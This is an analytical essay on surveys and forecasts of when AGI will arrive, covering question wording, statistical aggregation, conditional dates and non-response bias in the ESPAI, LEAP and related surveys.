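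In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus more on AGI. Its announcement, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025), said that it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, do less to build the wider effective altruism community, and set a much higher bar for new material on topics that don't bear on AGI. To support the claim that AGI by 2030 was plausible, the announcement listed the Metaculus forecast, an analysis by Epoch AI of the limits to scaling, the views of insiders at AI companies, and a discussion of the arguments by the research group Convergence Analysis. It didn't list any survey of AI researchers, though staff may have had the surveys in mind.

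80,000 Hours has since pushed back its expected date for AGI without changing its strategy. In early 2026 it replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade", according to a note to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. The strategy evidently did not depend on a difference of a few years, so a survey forecast that moved from 2047 to 2043 would presumably not have changed it either.

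Some of the strongest objections came from readers who did not dispute the date. Commenting on the announcement by 80,000 Hours and Bowerman, one reader argued that if AGI is only five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now. She also thought it would be very hard to rebuild a trusted adviser that covered many causes. Cody Fenwick replied for the organisation that such work remained important, but that its website did not reflect how urgent AI had become. They could have disagreed about the strategy even if they had agreed on how likely AGI was to arrive by any given date.

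### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

In February, the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on AI safety and other existential risks, surveyed attendees about both their AGI timelines and their spending priorities. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers made public. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. As in ESPAI, this definition depends on what AI could do, not on whether it has been adopted.

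The median attendee gave 2033 as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing. Half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. For a 25% chance, the median among the 48 people who answered was 2030. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office jobs alone, because they expected robotics to take longer. Even so, their dates are decades earlier than ESPAI's 2116 for automating all occupations, and the 10% of jobs that the attendees' definition of AGI leaves out can explain only part of the difference.

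Attendees also estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question combined two different outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not make the future bad.

Respondents rated how spending on each area should change, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, had the most support for an increase. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more spending on it. Work on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, scored −0.14.

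This slightly negative score combines views that differed by timeline. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards spending less. This is the most direct evidence here that a person's timeline is related to their views on spending, but it doesn't show that the timeline causes those views. People with earlier dates also tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), with dates accounting for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Some attendees may also have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another, while others assumed a growing one.

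Respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and they favoured advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. They may still consider it important, since the question was about additional resources and technical research already receives some.

The organisers had invited people who work on existential risk, so the high risk estimates are unsurprising. Some attendees had also read memos arguing for more work on human power grabs before they answered, although the organisers believe many had filled in the survey earlier. The results are useful for learning what a group with influence over funding thinks, but they do not show that the survey changed any grants.

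### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

A company that builds AI has to decide which safety methods to develop first. Some would offer stronger guarantees but might take many years, while others are rougher but could be ready soon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan for Google DeepMind, selects methods that the company could apply to its current systems at short notice. It calls this an "anytime" approach and leaves out slower foundational research.

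One of their premises is that nobody knows when "Exceptional AGI" will arrive. They use the term for AI that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. To show how widely forecasts vary, they cite the 50% dates from ESPAI's first three rounds (2047 to 2061) and many other kinds of estimates. These include the biological anchors median of 2052, which its author revised to 2040 two years later, and an 80% forecast on Metaculus that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, which requires convincing human judges in two-hour interviews that it is a person. They conclude that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including arrival by 2030.

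The surveys do little to support the early end of that range. ESPAI's median dates are among the later ones Shah and colleagues cite, and HLMI is a harder target than Exceptional AGI because it includes physical tasks. Without the surveys, the Metaculus forecast and the company's own analysis of computing power and data would still make 2030 look possible, so the case for being ready early would stand. The surveys serve as background, helping to show that AGI might also take decades, but the plan doesn't depend on it taking that long.

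A wide spread of forecasts does not prove that every date within it is plausible, since most of the forecasters could be wrong. Shah and colleagues partly answer this objection by citing the poor record of technology forecasting, including an analysis of 95 AI predictions in which experts contradicted one another and could not be shown to do better than non-experts. That record undermines confidence in late dates as much as in early ones. A company deciding what to have ready only needs to know that nobody can rule out 2030. However, planning for 2030 does not help research that needs fifteen years, which would be valuable if AGI arrived in 2050.

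In the same paper, Shah and colleagues also argue that AI could speed up AI research, leaving people very little time to react to new dangers. They count surveys of researchers as consistent with this, but again only as supporting evidence. They rely mainly on economic models and studies of the returns to software research.

### Forecasts for governments

Survey researchers have long hoped that governments would use their results. Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* that such work could help governments develop strategies for regulating AI, but this is a statement of intended use. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues likewise offers guidance to governments, advising planners to prepare for several timelines, but it doesn't record any government's decision.

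The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a more official role. It is the second report produced in response to a request from world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, who wanted an evidence base to inform decisions about general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations nominated experts to provide guidance. According to the foreword, the 2026 edition draws on new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts. The report brings expert forecasts to governments' attention, but they serve only as background until a government acts on them.

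A pilot study by the Institute and the evaluator METR shows how such forecasts can help a government and how little evidence may support them. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting AI progress answered questions about whether AI will speed up its own development. METR chose a measure called effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

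The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute will grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. The median expert gave it 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement disappeared, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. But both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on an existing test of day-long research tasks, because many already expected this to happen by 2027.

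For a government, the answers about month-long projects may be more useful than either group's starting probability, because they identify something it could watch for and use to trigger a planned response. An official given only the 20% and the 8% would have to choose which group to believe.

The experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration but not about its consequences. METR also asked them about four extreme events, involving a halving or doubling of world energy use in a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%, at least 36 times as high. Both groups gave higher figures when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Many superforecasters doubted that even AGI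 could overcome physical limits and human intervention so quickly.

The pilot had only eight experts, so replacing one or two could noticeably change a median. Only one of them had a doctorate in computer science, and on several questions individual answers differed by factors roughly in the thousands. METR describes the results as suggestive and says the experts do not represent the field. A ministry could reasonably use the pilot to decide what to monitor, but it would be a mistake to base a budget on the 20% figure.

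## How much do wording and averaging change the date?

The best-known 50% date for HLMI from ESPAI's 2023 round is 2047. The same survey yields 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on which answers one counts. Nearly all of this spread comes from question wording. The statistical method for combining answers affects the 50% date much less, although it can move the later part of the curve by centuries.

### From three numbers to a curve

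Each respondent gives three points for a milestone. For HLMI in 2023, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Those three points contain no probability for, say, 2035. They also can't be combined directly with the answers of someone who was given 10, 20 and 40 years and supplied the probabilities. AI Impacts solves both problems by turning each person's points into a full curve, using the gamma distribution. In a gamma distribution, the chance that the milestone exists within t years is

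F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

The number k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the person's three probabilities and t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the corresponding years. For someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years, a curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits well, giving about 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50.

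Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, found that the fitted curves matched more than 15% of responses extremely poorly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. He blames the fitting method, which minimises the sum of squared errors and so treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. The curve can therefore match two points almost exactly and miss the third by a wide margin. In the bad fits he examined, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one.

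Adamczewski found that the pooled curve barely changed when he used a better measure of error, other standard distributions, or flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. He does not fully understand why. One reason may be that most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Averaging three people

Once every respondent has a curve, AI Impacts averages the heights of all the curves in each year. A small example shows how this differs from taking the median of everyone's median date.

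Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe answer in 2023. In Ana's forecast, the chance that HLMI does *not* yet exist halves every 5 years. In Ben's it halves every 40 years, and in Chloe's every 60. (These are gamma curves with k = 1.) Their median dates are therefore 2028, 2063 and 2083, and the median of those dates is 2063.

| | By 2033 | By 2045 | By 2063 | By 2143 | By 2183 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 95% | Over 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
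| Ben | 16% | 32% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| Chloe | 11% | 22% | 37% | 75% | 84% |
| Average of the three | 34% | 50% | 62% | 88% | 93% |
| Middle value | 16% | 32% | 50% | 88% | 94% |

The average reaches 50% in 2045, 18 years before the median of the three dates. Ana's confidence raises it in the early years. After 2143, Chloe's doubts bring it slightly below the middle value.

Both methods are defensible, but they suit different purposes. The middle value for 2033 would stay at 16% whether Ana had said 20% or 99%. A planner worried about an early arrival may want an estimate that reflects that difference. The average does, but it also lets a few overconfident people move the early part of the curve.

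Averaging the *dates* would be much worse. AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. Three "never" answers among roughly 390 would be enough to produce that mean.

Some forecasting researchers recommend combining forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very confident forecasts. If one forecast is 10% and the other drops from 1% to 0.1%, the plain average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This method can't be applied directly to ESPAI because a single answer of 0% makes the whole result zero, and many respondents answer 0% or 100%.

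Adamczewski avoided this problem by capping the extreme answers. With the caps at about 10% and 90%, his method gave roughly the same curves as the plain average that AI Impacts uses. In effect, that average ignores the difference between a 10% chance and a 0.1% chance, which he finds odd in a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% dates. But someone who types 0% in a 15-minute questionnaire probably hasn't thought about whether they mean one in a hundred or one in a million, which is a reason not to take such answers literally.

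### How far the real dates move

Adamczewski's preferred version changes the calculation in three ways. It uses the flexible curves, takes the median of each year's probabilities instead of the average, and combines the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

| Answers used | Method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 (published as 2116) | 2843 |
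| HLMI and FAOL together | Median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 26-year difference in the table, from 2047 to 2073, comes almost entirely from mixing the answers about occupations with those about HLMI, rather than from better statistics. When Adamczewski applied his method to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates were very close to the published ones.

The choice between average and median affects the 80% dates. The combined 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% date for either milestone alone, which could not happen if all three rows used averages. An average cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents still put the chance near zero. The FAOL curve therefore reaches 80% only in 2843, after the sceptics' fitted curves have risen, so that year should not be read as a forecast.

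Respondents disagree sharply about when full automation of labor (FAOL) will happen. For FAOL by 2100, their individual curves fall into two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Any single line through such a group will misdescribe most of its members, so Adamczewski shades in the middle half of respondents around his line. That range runs from 1% to 60% for FAOL by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. He rates his confidence that the median beats the average as "very low", but he is very confident that showing the range is an improvement.

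### Years first or probabilities first

In 2023, people who answered fixed-probabilities questions gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, or by 2040. Grace and colleagues report 34 years, or 2057, for those who answered fixed-years questions. The software assigned people to the two formats at random, so the respondents' backgrounds can't explain the difference. The published date of 2047 combines the results from both formats.

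The wording effect also appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. When the survey team asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20. When they asked other people how likely HLMI was within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. The effect is even clearer for the job of retail salesperson. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people gave a 50% date of 2043 or earlier.

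The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is a stable feature of how people answer. One possible cause is that asking for the year of a 90% chance implies that such a year exists. People who doubt this have to type "never", whereas people given a list of years can express the same doubt by entering three small percentages. That would explain the later dates, but it wouldn't show which format is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues do not know.

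AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight, which is sensible when there is no reason to prefer either, but doing so does not remove the error. If one format better reflects people's considered view, the combined date of 2047 is off by seven or ten years, depending on which format that is.

Changes between rounds are more reliable than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept both question formats each time. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022, so researchers' expectations moved closer whichever format is used. Comparisons with other surveys need more care. Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security were asked for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 2033. The fairest ESPAI comparison is 2040, the figure from people who answered in the same format. Using it reduces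 the apparent gap between the surveys from 14 years to seven. The surveys also defined their targets differently, and the summit survey took place later.

### Every task or every occupation

The largest wording effect is the gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), two milestones that ought to arrive at about the same time. Different random groups of respondents answered each question, and they put FAOL later by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. A gap this large in all three surveys is unlikely to be due to chance.

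Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes, most of them in the preprint of their paper, and the published results allow a rough test of some.

**The assumption about disruption.** Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". If people expect a catastrophic war or an economic collapse, they should give later dates for FAOL. But the fear would have to be enormous. The HLMI curve passes 50% in 2047, while the FAOL curve has only reached 20% by 2051. If disruption were the whole explanation, then

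20% ≥ P(no major disruption by 2051) × 50%

and the chance of avoiding disruption could be at most 40%. Respondents would have to think it more likely than not, by at least 60 to 40, that some disaster will derail science within 28 years. (The sum treats the group as one person, so it is only a rough guide.) The assumption may account for part of the gap, but probably not for most of it.

The survey's other answers count against the idea that people picture hands and tools when they think of a plumber's occupation but only computer work when they think of "tasks". Respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, well before the HLMI date. Asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences (77 answers), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts,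 entertainment and media (39). Healthcare includes a lot of manual work, but most jobs in these fields do not depend mainly on it.

The question tells respondents to think about feasibility, but some may have given the year when they expect machines to actually replace people in every job. The survey team thinks this is possible, based on its experience testing the questions. Professional readers such as Sarma and colleagues have made the same mistake, and a respondent with a few seconds for each question could easily do so too. If adoption is slow, this misreading could add several decades to their answers.

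Earlier questions in the survey may have affected the dates people gave. Before people gave a date for FAOL, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to go, so they had just been thinking about the hardest cases. People who answered about HLMI had no such prompt, and some evidence suggests that they did not consider the hardest tasks. The pooled date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years away, while the date for HLMI, which is supposed to include every task, was 24 years away. Perhaps some respondents left out famous open problems because most human workers can't solve them either. Still, it looks as though many people answered the HLMI question from a general impression.

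The last two explanations seem the most promising. If people misread the FAOL question as being about adoption, 2047 is the better guide to what machines will be able to do, but if they forgot about the hard cases when they answered about HLMI, 2047 is too early. AI Impacts could distinguish between these explanations by giving half of the FAOL respondents the question without its preamble, and asking some of them afterwards what they took it to mean.

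Grace and colleagues produced a third estimate by asking people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then projecting that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than the 93 for FAOL. However, the projection is for a typical area, and machines would not be able to do everything until the slowest area reached human level.

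The exact FAOL date is also doubtful because it depends partly on extrapolation. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, and the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. A gamma curve through those points reaches 50% after about 150 years. These respondents gave no answers for years after 2073, so their contribution to the 2116 date is mostly extrapolation. Adamczewski found that other smooth curves give similar results, but they all extrapolate from the same three answers.

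### Which of the two dates people quote

Most users never face this problem because they see only one of the dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cite the 2023 survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but it clearly leans toward HLMI. AI Impacts has done the same in its own summaries. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), it led with the HLMI date and admitted that it was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation.

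Adamczewski proposes merging the two and publishing a single answer. He argues that readers will remember only one number, and that if AI Impacts presents two, they will pick the one that suits them. He also points out that the team already merges fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

The argument from consistency is fair, but merging two questions works best when they measure the same thing equally well. If a third of the people who answered about full automation of labor (FAOL) were thinking of adoption, the combined date of 2073 would mix a forecast of capability with a forecast of what employers will do. Adamczewski rates his confidence in merging them as moderate. Until someone finds the cause of the gap, quoting both dates is clumsier but gives readers a better idea of how uncertain the survey leaves the date.

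### Dates that come with an "if"

Readers can also misinterpret a date even when the respondents understood the question. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave 2050 as the date for AGI, but that date applies only if the panel recognises AGI before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for the result includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which a hurried reader will take to mean a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying the panel's conditional figures by the 80% gives only about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% in 2057 or 2058, so dropping the "if" makes the panel's date seem seven or eight years earlier than it is. The error is larger at higher probabilities. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, whereas the unconditional one does not reach 75% until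 close to 2100.

These figures are approximate, because the median of a set of products can differ from the product of the medians. Imagine three panelists:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Panelist B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Panelist C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, as in the real survey, but the median of the panelists' own unconditional forecasts is 27%. I chose the numbers to exaggerate the effect.

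 The Institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's two answers together before taking the median.

ESPAI's HLMI date also assumes that nothing badly disrupts science. The survey gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, so a planner who sees a 15% chance of a disruption that would prevent it should lower that figure to about 43%.

### Forecasts of what other people will say

LEAP's designers want to score their panelists, but an opinion about whether AI progress was "rapid" can't be scored. Some LEAP questions therefore ask panelists to predict how the panel itself will later judge the matter. One of these questions caused a dispute in November 2025.

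Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid description, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The Institute then asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for actual progress. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The Institute's report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

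Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through why it matters. Take a panelist who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will pick "rapid" should then be

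23% × 90% + 77% × 20% = 36%

The Institute asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid", which is different from a forecaster's own probability that progress will be rapid. Suppose a forecaster expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The Institute scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of those two figures weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, say 35%. If the Institute had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%.

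The calculation can also be done in reverse. With the same expectations about her colleagues, a panelist who carefully worked out an answer of 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. Few panelists can have been that careful. The question filled three and a half pages, mostly with the descriptions, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Many panelists, though there is no way to tell how many, probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report was close to the truth by accident.

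The Institute corrected the wording, and the report by Murphy and colleagues now gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The team defended the design, arguing that it allows scoring and that a panel's collective judgement deserves more trust than any one member's. It also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, which titotal accepted. The correction only changes how the report describes the question, so we still can't tell what the respondents meant. titotal suggests asking people directly for their own probability and adding a question about the panel that can be scored later.

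The 2026 question about AGI is less exposed to this problem because it asks for a probability, though still one about the panel's verdict.

### Before quoting a date

Someone who wants to put one of these dates in a briefing should go back to the question and check a few things:

- What has to exist by that date, and whether the question is about capability, adoption or other people's agreement.
- Whether respondents had to assume anything, and what happens to the probability without the assumption.
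- Whether they supplied years or probabilities. If the survey used both formats, the separate results are worth quoting.
- Whether the figure is a pooled curve, a median of individual answers or a share of respondents. A phrase such as "half of researchers think" can rest on a median or a share, but not on a pooled curve.
- Whether the same survey asked a similar question and got a very different answer.

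"Experts expect AGI by 2047" fails nearly all of these checks. An accurate version would be: "In October 2023, the pooled forecast of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, if nothing seriously disrupts science. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116." AI Impacts advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates. They are better used as a reason for more careful analysis than as exact numbers to act on.

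## Do the people who answer represent AI researchers?

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 2,778 of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses (15%) replied. If the other 85% hold different views, the results misrepresent the field, even if the questions were perfectly worded. Collecting more answers in the same way would not help, because non-response bias, unlike random error, doesn't shrink as a sample grows.

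### The widest possible range

Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Taking 40% as a round figure, the share among everyone invited is

15% × 40% + 85% × u

where u is the share among those who did not answer. If none of them would have given 10% or more, the total is 6%. If all of them would have, it is 91%. The dates are just as exposed. The published curve is a plain average of individual curves, so a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 among respondents is compatible with anything from 7.5% to 92.5% among everyone invited. By comparison, if the 2,778 were a random sample, the 40% would be accurate to within about two percentage points.

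The extremes are implausible. The 6% figure would be right only if none of the nearly 16,000 people who didn't respond were worried, even though two in five respondents were. But to narrow the range, we need to know something about why people responded.

### Why people answered

Most recipients could not have decided whether to respond based on their views about risk, because the invitation did not mention it. The invitation named some of the team and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey covered risk. In 2022 Katja Grace tried invitations with different logos, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. According to AI Impacts, each combination had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She changed other things at the same time,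 so this is only rough evidence that the logos made no difference.

About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. If researchers who find the subject absurd were quitting in annoyance, more of them should have dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction.

This argument has a gap, though, because about 15% of the people who looked at the questions, roughly 490, left without answering any. They could see up to three pages, and the third mentions human extinction. If all of them were unworried, including them would lower the 40% to 34%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions because he thought many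 of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 people who answered and 589 who did not. The differences were larger than the published abstract suggests in reporting that most groups responded at similar rates.

| Group | Likelihood of answering, compared with the average | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% | Same 5% median for extinction or similar as academics |
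| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% | No significant effect of citations on the HLMI date |
| People in Asia | 84% | Those who studied there expected HLMI 11 years sooner and gave a 10% median risk |

A low response rate in one group distorts the overall result only if that group also answers differently, and then only in proportion to its size. If two fifths of the people invited had studied in Asia and they responded at 84% of the average rate, they would make up 34% of respondents. Weighting them back up to 40% would bring the HLMI date forward by less than a year and raise the risk figures slightly, which is the opposite of what critics of the survey expect for risk. Women were about a tenth of respondents and would be perhaps 15% of an unbiased sample. Even if the share giving worried answers were 20 points lower among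 women than among men, correcting for this would lower the overall figure by only one point.

Earlier surveys found similar results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* surveyed researchers in 2016 and got a 21% response rate. It compared respondents with 399 researchers who had not replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country. *Forecasting AI Progress* got a 20% response rate in 2019. Its respondents were less productive and less cited than non-respondents, and more often worked in universities.

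People who care a great deal about AI risk are probably keener to take part, and a few wrote to make sure that like-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them put the risk at 10% or more, excluding them would only lower the share of respondents who did so from 40% to 33%.

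Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts relies heavily on this result, since someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to fill in a survey because of it. The result is good evidence that campaigners do not produce the 5% median, but weaker evidence about the 40% figure, because so many people type exactly 5% that the median hardly moves. Grace calculates that the median would stay at 5% even if the least worried tenth or so had not responded. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among people who had thought about the question more.

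### What if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to put a size on the remaining bias in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024). Suppose that researchers who give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe are k times as likely to answer as the rest. If they make up a share s of respondents, their true share p is

p = s / [s + k × (1 − s)]

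If s is 40% and k is 3, p is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.8), or about 18%, which Christiano rounds to 20%. The table below gives p for other values of k. Its middle columns show how much the two groups' response rates would have to differ for the overall response rate to be 15%.

| Worried researchers' likelihood of answering, compared with the rest | Response among the worried | Response among the rest | True share who are worried |
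|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| Equal | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| One and a half times | 20% | 13% | 31% |
| Twice | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| Three times | 33% | 11% | 18% |

Christiano finds it implausible that researchers' opinions about risk changed their likelihood of answering by a factor of three, and would be surprised by a factor of two. Working in a university instead of a company, or being junior instead of senior, changed that likelihood by a factor of about 1.5, and those traits affect how busy people are and how much $50 matters to them. An opinion about risk should matter less when the invitation says nothing about risk. If such an indirect link could double the likelihood of answering, many other traits should too, and they cannot all have such large effects at once. He therefore thinks the true share might be 30% or 50%.

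He was replying to a reader called lilly, who thought she could learn very little about researchers in general from a 15% response rate. She pointed out that leading medical journals ask for at least 60% in surveys they publish. Grace and colleagues reply to this kind of complaint by noting that the median response rate across 199 surveys was 26%, and that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%. This comparison shows that the survey was competently run, but not that its result is unbiased, since the other surveys may be biased too.

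lilly is right that the response rate leaves room for a large error. Christiano's point is that room for an error isn't evidence of one, and that a critic should say how big it is and what would cause it. Neither of them had a direct measurement. lilly's main evidence that most researchers are unconcerned was what two computer science professors had told her, and a professor's circle of colleagues is a much worse sample than ESPAI's. A range of 30% to 50% seems a fair reading of the evidence, with a small chance that the truth lies well outside it.

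### What the checks cannot exclude

All of AI Impacts' comparisons use public information, such as a person's employer and citation count, but the opinions of people who didn't respond are not public. Two professors of the same age, in the same country and with the same number of citations could differ about AI risk, and that difference could be why only one of them replied.

In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people who did not want to take part could explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of them gave reasons related to their views, saying they did not want the survey to help campaigns for slowing AI down or draw attention away from other problems. If a tenth of all non-respondents stayed away for such reasons and none of them was worried, the 40% would fall to about 37%, but answers from a dozen volunteers can't establish that share. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist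 at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email to ask for more work. She suspects this leaves the survey with more junior people.

Surveyors could test whether respondents are representative by picking a smaller group at random and trying much harder to reach everyone in it. lilly suggested offering $100 each to a random 4,000 researchers. If 30% accepted, the rewards would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 she estimated for the actual survey. Grace replied that her team had tried $100 the year before and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. AI Impacts still lists much larger payments to some respondents as a possible way to measure the bias. Money may not be enough to persuade well-paid people, and telephone calls or requests from colleagues might work better.

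Even if everyone invited had responded, there would still be the question of whom to invite. Mitchell objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors may well rank the dangers of AI differently. The choice of conferences seems to matter less for dates. Toby Walsh's 2017 survey covered a broader range of specialists, and its median date for HLMI was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, very close to ESPAI's 2061 from the previous year. Joshua Blake, another reader of Grace's post, raised a bias that changing the mailing list would not fix. People go into AI research partly because they expect the technology to work, so the whole profession may lean towards early dates.

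### Other ways to find respondents

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recruited random attendees in person at AI conferences in the summer of 2018, collecting 406 email addresses. About 40% of the people who agreed to take part completed the survey. That is far higher than ESPAI's 15%, but it leaves out everyone who declined when approached.

Later email surveys had lower response rates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed machine learning authors in May 2024, and only 6.2% of those invited took part, although the invitation was as neutral as ESPAI's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) got responses from 10% of 1,090 people, or about 109, which leaves small groups once they are split into safety researchers, AI researchers and engineers.

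A team at University College London reached more people than ESPAI. It reported its results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and in the summer of 2024 it emailed a random 99,516 of them, offering no payment. Of those emailed, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 remained in the analysis.

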